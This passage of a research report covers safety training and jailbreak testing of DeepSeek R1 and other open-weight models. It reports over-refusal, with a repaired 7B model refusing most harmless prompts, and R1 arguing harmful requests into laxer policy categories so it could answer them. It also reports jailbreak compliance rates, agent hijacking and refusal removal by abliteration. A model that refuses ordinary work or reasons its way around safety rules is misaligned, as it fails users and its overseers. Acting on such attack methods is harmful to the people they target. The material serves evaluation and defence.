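| *SafeChain* prompts with GPT-3.5's replies | 40,000 | 8B | 53.4% → 1.9% | Coding: 40.4 → 17.4 |
| *Safety Tax*, short refusals | 1,000 | 32B | 50.7% → 6.3% | Science: 55.6 → 40.4 |
| *RealSafe-R1* | 15,000 | 8B | Harm score 0.36 → 0.00 | Average of four tests: 55.4 → 54.6 |
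| *STAR-1* | 1,000 | 8B | 40.9% → 0.0% | Average of five tests: 56.3 → 55.2 |

*SafeChain* used the distilled 70B model to generate five replies to each of 50,000 prompts. It kept the 40,000 prompts for which Llama Guard rated all five replies safe, with one reply for each. More than half of these prompts were harmless. Training on this data preserved the models' coding ability but did not make them refuse reliably, perhaps because the 70B model was itself often unsafe and the filter removed the prompts it had the most trouble answering safely.

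For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on the same prompts with replies from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning traces. This improved safety much more but cut the coding score by more than half. Since the prompts were the same, the loss must come from the replies. Training on short answers apparently taught the models to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on their short refusals, each with a brief, fixed trace. All three models then refused nearly every harmful question, and training s1.1 took ten minutes on eight high-end graphics cards. But s1.1's average reasoning score fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the instruction-tuned model it came from. The researchers called this loss the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

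The two later repairs cast doubt on that conclusion. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave R1 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, with instructions to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if it found any. They kept only the replies that contained an explicit refusal, so the distilled models learned to refuse from traces in R1's usual style. The models' average score on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for no compliance to 1 for full compliance, fell to 0.00 for all five sizes tested.

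Zhang, Zeng and colleagues say that this did not compromise reasoning, which is nearly true. Their general average includes a truthfulness test on which every repaired model improved. Without that test, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points for four of the five models and rose by 1.2 points for the other.

The larger drawback was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the 32B model refused 18.8% outright, up from 4.8%, and the 7B model refused 88.8%, up from 8.4%. A 7B model that refuses most such questions would be of little use to anyone who asks about medicine, crime fiction or computer security, though the researchers call the increase in refusals slight. All of their training prompts were harmful, so the models had no examples of when not to refuse.

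Wang and colleagues used much less data and filtered it more heavily. They started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. Given a safety policy, R1 wrote a reasoned reply to each instruction. GPT-4o scored the replies for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers selected 1,000 of these, balanced across subjects and sources. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Across five distilled models, the average safety score over four benchmarks rose by 40.0 points, and the average reasoning score fell by 1.1. The four benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the safety score does not measure over-refusal.

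Small changes in reasoning scores are hard to interpret in several of these experiments. DeepSeek warns that reasoning models repeat themselves more and give unstable results when randomness is switched off, and *SafeChain* and *STAR-1* both tested them that way. In *SafeChain*, the 8B model's score on 30 competition maths problems rose from 16.7% to 43.3% after safety training. DeepSeek had measured 50.4% for the original model with randomness on, so the 16.7% was probably too low, and the safety data is unlikely to have improved the model's maths that much.

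Papers from 2026 treat the safety tax as something better training can reduce. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including one that freezes, during safety training, the parameters most important for reasoning. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds on a method called ThinkSafe, in which the model being repaired writes its own refusals. An added instruction tells the model to refuse, a safety classifier filters the replies, and the model then trains on the replies that pass. This takes the approach of *RealSafe-R1* a step further, because the examples match the style of the model that learns from them.

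*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax formally. If *J*(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀).

When Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the model's tax. By this definition, the tax on s1.1 was 30.9 points with the short refusals and 7.1 with SafeChain examples. But the definition leaves out over-refusal, which a fair account of a repair also needs to include. The repaired 7B model from *RealSafe-R1* had a tax of only about one point on its four reasoning tests, even though it refused most of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

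### Reasoning over a written safety policy

*RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1* both drew on deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for its o-series models and later for gpt-oss. Ordinary safety training shows a model which requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rule. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the rules, so it can work out in its reasoning trace which one applies before it answers.

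For *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues wrote policies for eight kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm, based on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and instructions for handling different requests. R1 had the policy in its prompt when it wrote the example replies, but the researchers left the policy out of the final training examples, so the distilled models had to learn to recall the relevant rules without being given them.

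Wang and colleagues describe OpenAI's version as a costly combination of supervised training and reinforcement learning on private data. *STAR-1* used supervised training alone, so its results don't show how much OpenAI's reinforcement learning adds.

The method depends on the model applying the policy faithfully, and R1 did not always do so. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues gave R1 written policies, it sometimes made elaborate arguments that a harmful request belonged in a less restricted category, then answered it. They therefore dropped the detailed policies and used only plainly unacceptable requests. Wang and colleagues kept the policies but discarded about 94% of R1's replies because they did not get full marks. A capable reasoning model can evidently use a written rule to justify either refusing or answering, so it also has to learn which conclusions are acceptable.

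Reasoning can support refusal when models are trained on the right examples. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models learned more reliably from their data than ordinary models, which were more likely to lose other abilities. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open-weight models and found that the three safest, including both gpt-oss models, were reasoning models, while the distilled R1 models were less safe than the models they came from. This comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since gpt-oss differs from the R1 models in many other ways.

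### Does a cheap repair mean that the gap was a choice?

If university researchers could restore refusals in less than an hour, DeepSeek could presumably have done the same before release. DeepSeek had far more computing power, and R1 generated the example replies for both *RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1*. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue that R1's reasoning already identified many risks and that the model lacked only a clear specification of how to respond to them.

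This argument is fairly strong for the distilled models. DeepSeek says it skipped reinforcement learning for them, although it expected this training to improve their performance, because it wanted to demonstrate distillation and leave the reinforcement learning to other researchers. DeepSeek does not say whether it considered the effect on safety, so its choice to train the models less does not show that it wanted them to comply with harmful requests.

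The evidence that a little extra training can repair refusal is weaker for full-size R1, which none of the four experiments used. R1 had already been trained with a safety reward, and its unsafe rate on StrongREJECT was much lower than those of the distilled models, so it had less to gain from learning to refuse blunt requests. R1's worst results came under jailbreaks, where the evidence for such repairs is mixed. The 8B model's unsafe rate on ready-made jailbreak prompts fell to 7.2% after the training in *STAR-1*. But when Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attacked their repaired 32B model with a program that rewrites prompts, its harm score was still 0.27, compared with 0.73 before the repair and 0.00 without an attack.

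A company also might not release a repair that works in a paper. It would first have to check that the repair does not make the model refuse ordinary users, which is the best-documented side effect of these repairs. The groups also worked after R1's release, when published tests had already shown them what to fix. Their results show that DeepSeek could, for very little money, have made its distilled models much better at refusing direct harmful requests, but not that an equally small effort would have protected R1 against the kind of attack Cisco used.

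## Common tests of downloaded and API-served models

R1 looked safe on some sets of requests and unsafe on others, so a fair comparison of open and closed models has to use the same requests and the same judge for both. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published such a comparison in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, an updated R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, refused most malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak and no filter.

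### A common jailbreak against R1-0528

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). The 94% figure is for R1-0528, the May 2025 update to R1. CAISI calls it DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

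DeepSeek also found a large gap between bare R1 and o1 when it tested them with ready-made jailbreak templates. DeepSeek had no reason to make R1 look bad, so the evidence for such a gap does not depend on trusting the US government.

CAISI's summary doesn't include success rates for the same requests without the jailbreak. The FlagEval test is a rough substitute. In it, about 30% of direct requests to R1-0528 succeeded, compared with at most 6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. If CAISI's requests were about as hard to refuse as FlagEval's, the jailbreak roughly tripled R1-0528's rate and hardly changed the US models' rates. This comparison is only an indication, because the two tests used different requests and probably different standards.

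CAISI's test used a common jailbreak. Developers can train new models to resist it, and providers can update their filters, but a downloaded copy of R1-0528 stays as it was in May 2025. The test therefore partly measures how well each developer had kept up with published attacks. In early 2025, Cisco's automated search succeeded on far more than 8% of requests to each closed model. Those models were older, but a similar search would probably have narrowed the gap in CAISI's test.

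CAISI also reports a second weakness: agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that derailed the user's task. This is different from poor refusals, though readers could easily confuse the two. The user is the victim of such an attack, whereas a refusal is meant to stop a user who wants to do harm, so a model could resist these attacks well and still refuse poorly, or the reverse.

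### An open-weight model on the US side

OpenAI's gpt-oss could help separate the effect of open weights from effects specific to DeepSeek. CAISI lists it among the four US models it evaluated, but does not specify in its summary which of them it included in the jailbreak test.

If the 8% is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss could have answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. With fewer models in the average, that limit would be lower. Either way, gpt-oss would have answered a far smaller share than R1-0528, and open weights alone could not explain R1-0528's rate of 94%. If CAISI left gpt-oss out, the 8% describes only closed models and can't show whether open weights explain that rate.

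The news article *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. If the US range covers individual models, including gpt-oss, then gpt-oss did about as well as the closed models. But the DeepSeek range does not include CAISI's 94%, so the article's figures may come from a different measure.

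Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through vendors' APIs. This seems unlikely for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because their developers do not publish the weights. In its 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs. If it also did so in 2025, filters may have contributed to the 8% figure.

The low rates for gpt-oss-120b in the FlagEval test remain better evidence about open weights, but they cover only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

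### CAISI's mandate and its critics

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the agency's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems" and foreign influence. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that the report shows American AI dominating and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This assignment gives CAISI an incentive to pick tests on which Chinese models do badly and to put the worst results in its summary.

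Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a "political hit piece". Hartford develops uncensored models, so he too has a stake in the argument. He does not dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained US ones, which he attributes to lower spending on safety training. He objects to the conclusions CAISI drew from this.

CAISI's evaluation included another open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford says it compared DeepSeek with none. He argues that a comparison with open models such as Llama or Mistral would have shown a general weakness of open models. He calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test result. He is right that one such model is a weak basis for comparison, especially when the summary does not give its score.

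He also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can run. If the jailbreak test was one of these, outsiders cannot check how harmful the requests were or how strictly CAISI judged the replies. However, keeping requests private prevents developers from training their models on them.

CAISI's later work makes deliberate bias seem less likely, since it includes findings that favour Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive US alternative on five of seven benchmarks, though that evaluation covered capability and cost, not refusals. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not test harmful requests either. It measured political censorship, meaning how far the model's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points.

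### GLM-5.2 without a filter

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. The assessment includes refusal tests and describes how CAISI served each model.

CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through APIs, with the filters that the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, as someone hosting them privately might. All the models kept their trained refusals.

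| Test | Size | Result for bare GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests, asked directly | 30 requests | Refused most |
| The same requests with a public jailbreak | 30 requests | Refused most |
| Developing software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Not stated | Answered more often than the US models, less often than the other Chinese models |

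CAISI gave each of the 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are also part of ordinary security work. For the jailbreak test, it tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. This is a harder test than applying one common technique to every model, and GLM-5.2 still fully complied with only a small share of the requests. With a sample this small, however, even a model that complied with none of the 30 requests could have an underlying compliance rate of up to about 11%, by the same interval method as for Cisco's 50.

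By contrast, R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests under a common jailbreak. The two tests are not equivalent, because the later one covered only cyber requests and used its own scoring. But the model in the later test refused most of these requests without a filter, which shows that trained refusals can resist public jailbreaks on their own.

CAISI also measured how useful each reply was by counting how many relevant keywords it contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies to the cyber requests. A test that measures only whether the model complied would not detect this.

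### When nobody states a malicious purpose

In the exploit tasks, each model received a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had a known vulnerability. It also received the patch for that vulnerability and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. CAISI recorded how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its provider stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused during the ten tasks.

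CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when the request is not framed as overtly malicious. Its refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose than on the danger of the task. If so, a user may be able to get help without a jailbreak by leaving out the reason for the request.

However, refusing such tasks would also hinder security researchers, who build exploits to find out how serious a vulnerability is and may give a model the same instructions. A zero refusal rate is therefore harder to call a failure here than on requests with an explicit criminal purpose. Ten tasks are also too few for a firm estimate, as GLM-5.2 could refuse up to about 28% of similar tasks and still have refused none of these.

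CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, and found much the same. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

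These tasks measured capability rather than refusal, and testers measuring capability have good reason to choose tasks that models will attempt. In this evaluation, the institutes also had the filters on the closed US models switched off, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. The US models reached step 28.5 on average, but that figure does not show whether the public versions would have refused. It does show that risk depends on capability as well as compliance, since the closed models would have been more useful to someone misusing them if their safeguards had let them help.

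### Biology and the limits of the comparison

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

This is also the comparison where filters may matter most. The US models ran with any classifiers their developers had set up for particular subjects, while GLM-5.2 had only its training. Anthropic, for example, has built classifiers aimed at chemical weapons and similar dangers. If a classifier blocks a biology question, CAISI's test counts that as a refusal by the US model, even though the model's weights might not have produced one.

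In all of CAISI's refusal tests of GLM-5.2, the US models were closed and had filters, while the Chinese models were open-weight and had none. The results therefore cannot show whether nationality, release policy or filtering made the difference. Running gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, locally alongside GLM-5.2 would have helped, as would testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API.

The comparison among the Chinese models avoids this problem because all of them ran on CAISI's servers without a filter, so their differences must come mainly from the models themselves. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the biology questions than the others and appeared more resistant to jailbreaks. Open-weight models evidently differ a good deal in how well their developers have trained them to refuse.

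CAISI warns that its results understate how easily people could misuse the open models, because it tested them only with prompts. Someone who has the weights can also alter them to remove the refusals, a procedure known as abliteration, and GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks would then make no difference.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, used a similar design to test many more models. It launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with an article, *Toward a safer future*. The company tested closed models through their developers' endpoints and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It says this simulates how "a motivated actor" could use each model.

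The index combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive cyber operations, child safety, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It excludes bias, manipulation and political preference because the right response on these topics is a matter of judgement.

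This choice makes the scoring less controversial, since few people would defend answering the harmful requests. But a good score may be weak evidence of how a model handles ambiguous tasks, such as the exploit development that GLM-5.2 never refused.

An index score is not a refusal rate. Artificial Analysis also gives each model harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, so that a model cannot win by refusing everything. It then takes a weighted mean that favours refusals. In the simplest version, with *R* as the share of harmful requests refused, *C* as the share of harmless requests answered and *w* as the weight on refusals,

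score = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*, where *w* is more than ½.

Suppose, for illustration, that refusals count twice as much as harmless answers, so that *w* is ⅔. A model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one scores 80. So does a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only half of the harmless ones. Anyone worried about misuse would consider the two very different, while a medical publisher might prefer the first. Artificial Analysis charts the refusal rate separately, which is the better figure to compare with the other tests of R1 and its successors.

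The design works for measuring what a person could get from each model by the easiest ordinary route, but it does not cover everything a motivated actor could do, such as downloading a version with the refusals removed.

The same design may be too harsh on open-weight models for a company choosing a model for its own product. Artificial Analysis says that the index should help users and decision-makers choose, but a careful company would not run an open model without safeguards and could add its own filter. Cisco's *How Safe Are GPT-OSS Safeguard Models* describes "safeguard" versions of gpt-oss that are specialised for classifying content for safety, and Hartford recommends similar models from Meta and Alibaba.

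Adding a filter can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for R1 and o1 under DeepSeek's jailbreak templates. A test that always runs open models without filters will not show such a reversal.

### How to count a blocked request

A test that counts a filter's block as a refusal measures the service rather than the model's training. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. This helps, but it cannot fully separate the effects of filters from those of training, because the model might have refused a blocked request anyway.

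In its own comparison, the cloud company Ubicloud instead excludes any prompt that a provider blocks before it reaches the model, and reports the block separately. It found that open models matched its baseline of frontier models on standard benchmarks, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. This agrees with the FlagEval results for gpt-oss, but not with those for R1-0528, which was well behind GPT-5 and Claude on direct requests. Open models evidently vary too much to be judged as a group.

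Leaving out blocked prompts can bias the measured rate of harmful replies, because a filter does not block at random. For example, suppose a closed model without a filter would give harmful replies to 12 of 100 requests, and a filter blocks 40 of those requests. If the model would have refused all 40 anyway, the 12 harmful replies remain among 60 requests, and the measured rate is 20%. If the 40 include all 12 that the model would have answered, the measured rate is 0%. The true rate without a filter is 12% in both cases. Counting blocks as refusals would give 12% in the first case and 0% in the second, so neither method reliably recovers the true rate.

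The direct solution is to test the closed model with its filter off. Most outsiders can't do this, but CAISI apparently can. For the capability tests in its assessment of GLM-5.2, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards disabled but trained refusals still active. For the refusal tests, it used the public versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Testing both versions of these two models on the cyber and biology requests would show how much of the US models' advantage comes from filters, and would make the comparison with unfiltered GLM-5.2 a fair test of training.

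### Newer models refuse direct requests

The latest results suggest that models from the leading open-weight developers and their closed rivals differ less clearly in their responses to direct harmful requests than they did in 2025. In FAR.AI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every such request. Pelrine reports that the requests covered cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests.

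R1 did much worse on the direct requests about weapons and drugs in *Thoughtology*. DeepSeek has probably improved its training since then, but by how much is uncertain. Even R1 refused nearly all the blunt requests in SimpleSafetyTests, so a new set of obvious requests can make almost any model look safe. If the requests went through a developer's API, a filter could also account for some of the refusals.

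Jailbreaks still succeeded on nearly all of FAR.AI's requests to both models. Cisco's 2026 study also found that closed models did not uniformly resist attacks spread over a conversation.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect score and GLM-5.2's lack of refusals in the exploit tasks come from different models and very different requests. FAR.AI's direct requests were openly harmful. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly harmful requests, but it refused none of the exploit tasks when they came without a stated malicious purpose. A developer can therefore report near-perfect refusal on direct requests while its model helps with dangerous work that isn't labelled as dangerous.

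### The same weights on different servers

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API or any other hosting company, and it warns that results on those services may differ, especially for security and safeguards. Customers may not know whether a host has added a filter or altered the model.

Testers can easily overlook compression. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics questions to check that compression had not damaged the model. This was a sensible check of ability, but given Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about compression, a model could pass it and still refuse less than the original.

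AppSOC's two conflicting results for R1 do not show how much the host matters, because the company did not explain what had changed between them. A useful test would send identical requests to the developer's API, several other hosts and a private copy of the published weights, all with the same system prompt and randomness settings. Repeating each request would show how much the replies vary by chance. If the private copy answered requests that a host declined, the tester could check whether that host was using a filter or an altered model. The tester would have to finish quickly, because a host can change its service at any time.

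Such differences matter most to businesses and their customers, who get whatever protection their host provides. People intent on misuse can look for the least protective host or run the model themselves, if they have the hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre graphics processors, which few individuals own. A person without such hardware would have to rent it, use a smaller model or depend on a host that might be running a filter.

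## What misuse the developers planned for

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without a filter because people who host the model privately may do the same. Any developer that publishes weights has to decide how far to plan for such users. Its threat assumptions cover who might misuse a model, how, and which safeguard should stop them. DeepSeek's documents on R1 deal mostly with what a public chatbot should not say, and leave protecting downloaded copies to whoever runs them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks focused on weapons, cyberattacks and other severe dangers. DeepSeek published a similar policy in December 2026.

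### What DeepSeek wrote about R1

The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* names two dangers. A jailbreak could, for example, get the model to write a plan for making explosives, and the model's reasoning ability would make the plan more workable. Someone could also fine-tune the public model and damage its built-in protections. DeepSeek tested the first with its jailbreak templates but reports no test of the second.

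The statement is weak evidence of what the company had in mind when it released R1, because the first version of the paper does not include the statement.

The instructions DeepSeek wrote for its filter say more about its everyday concerns. Besides jailbreaks, illegal activity and discrimination, the eleven standards cover:

- profanity, harsh criticism and mockery;
- language that stirs up panic or social division, including predictions of an earthquake or a stock market crash within six months;
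- unverified high-risk investment tips, lottery predictions and harmful medical advice;
- promises the assistant cannot keep, such as signing a contract or sending an email;
- help with using the dark web or getting round network restrictions.

Another standard requires replies to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. A single standard covers weapons, controlled biochemicals, hacking and illegal gambling. The instructions do not rank help with a biological weapon as more serious than a rude remark. DeepSeek may treat the two differently when deciding which replies to retract, but it does not explain how the system makes that decision.

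These are the concerns of a company that runs a public chatbot, where an insult or a bad stock tip can lead to complaints or trouble with a regulator. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a similar filter and adapt the standards to their needs. But it released R1 under the MIT License, which puts no limits on how people use the model, so developers can ignore the advice.

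### Frameworks for severe harms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines levels at which it must have stronger safeguards. When R1 came out, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. It listed cyberattacks for further study but set no formal threshold for them. Both companies begin by considering how much a capable model could help someone cause very large harm.

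DeepSeek's filter standards apply to single replies, while these frameworks govern decisions about releasing a model, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic also have usage policies that cover everyday harms such as harassment and fraud. In January 2025, DeepSeek had no public framework for severe harms, though it had made some general promises in December 2024 as one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed at the time that concern about risk was growing along with the models' capabilities.

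The missing framework and the priorities behind it can't fully explain R1's poor results on direct requests about weapons and drugs in *Thoughtology*, because V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier, did far better on them. Those priorities are consistent with DeepSeek's use of a filter that applies one broad list to everything, whereas Anthropic built special classifiers for chemical weapons.

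### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China, including through an API. These companies must prevent content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or extremism, or spreads ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

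A 2024 technical standard turned these duties into tests of refusal. It required providers to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The questions to refuse had to cover two groups of risks, violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. The first group included terrorism, violence and threats to state power, but the standard did not single out chemical or biological weapons.

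In the China Unicom test, R1 refused close to the 95% this standard requires for questions about violating values, but only about a third of those about discrimination. The low rate for discrimination does not mean that DeepSeek broke the rules, because the test used different questions from the standard's, and many of them may have been suitable for a careful answer.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not seem to cover publishing weights on an international website, although they do cover DeepSeek's own app. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a December 2026 article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, likewise says that Chinese regulation had mainly covered public online services inside the country. It adds that companies saw the weights they published abroad as research tools and a way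 to catch up with American rivals.

The rules can still affect published weights indirectly. If a company trains one model for both its Chinese app and public release, the published weights will probably include the refusals it trained to satisfy the regulator. The company could instead meet the requirements with a filter, which would leave the published weights without that protection. Under the 2024 standard, companies building public services on someone else's model were also to use one registered with the authorities, which gives developers a reason to make their open models acceptable to the authorities.

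Chinese officials have since paid more attention to severe risks. According to Actualno, the country's standards committee published a third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, the first to warn that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist shutdown.

### Did R1 learn to refuse different things?

A model that answers dangerous questions but avoids political ones may have had plenty of refusal training, but not on dangerous subjects. Reports of political censorship in R1 appeared soon after its release. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes users' examples, including a flat refusal to discuss 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and a locally run copy of DeepSeek that repeated propaganda lines. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP claims that the model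 covertly censors information "pursuant to Chinese law".

CAISI has measured this more systematically and calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it has tested. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English. In CAISI's earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the US models. Ticong puts V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. The 12% and 26% figures are not comparable because CAISI enlarged its question set between the two evaluations.

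These scores show a political slant, not a refusal rate. A model repeats a talking point when it answers a question about Taiwan with the government's position, but not when it declines to answer. The slant could come from refusal training or from the model's original training text. DeepSeek trained its base model mostly on Chinese and English web pages and e-books, and Chinese websites are censored.

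The slant seems to be at least partly in the weights. The local copy described by Human Rights in China presumably had no DeepSeek filter. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained further to answer political questions the original avoided. The extra training would have been pointless if a filter had caused all the avoidance.

DeepSeek's safety report does not mention this kind of refusal. The 28 kinds of harm in the company's in-house test do not include political dissent or criticism of a government, and DeepSeek has not published the guidelines it used to label replies safe or unsafe for R1's safety reward. R1 probably did learn to avoid some subjects that American models discuss freely. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of R1's safety training went into avoiding these subjects, or whether that left less room for training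 on weapons and cybercrime.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two reasoning models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI trained them to refuse harmful requests, and the larger one had the lowest unsafe rates on direct requests in the FlagEval comparison.

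For its release decision, however, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove those refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. This is a harder test than only removing refusals, because the fine-tuning was also meant to add dangerous skills.

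The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk, even if malicious users obtained them.

OpenAI relied on trained refusals for people who run its model unmodified. For hostile experts, who could retrain the model, it relied on evidence of what the model could be taught to do. DeepSeek tested the unmodified R1, including against jailbreaks, but did not test retrained versions.

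The OpenAI test has weaknesses. The company was judging its own product, and the result depends on how well its researchers did the fine-tuning. People outside OpenAI keep the weights, so they have no time limit for finding better techniques. The comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks from its models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian 程茜, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek concentrates on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The first two are also central to OpenAI's framework, and none of the four resembles the bad language or stock tips covered by the filter's rules.

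DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. Its evaluators first consider what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available for that form of access reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) explains the second step with DeepSeek's example of deception, which distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has both the ability and the tendency.

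In each of the four areas, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier reference models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
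| L3 | At or above the frontier reference level | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says that every candidate for open release must undergo tests without service-level safeguards, because other people could run it that way. R1 did worst under this condition in DeepSeek's own tests. At L2, DeepSeek also gives priority to safeguards that keep working after release and considers releasing the model in stages. A filter on DeepSeek's servers stops working when people run the model themselves. Trained refusals keep working only if those people leave them in place, but removing dangerous material from the training data may be harder to undo.

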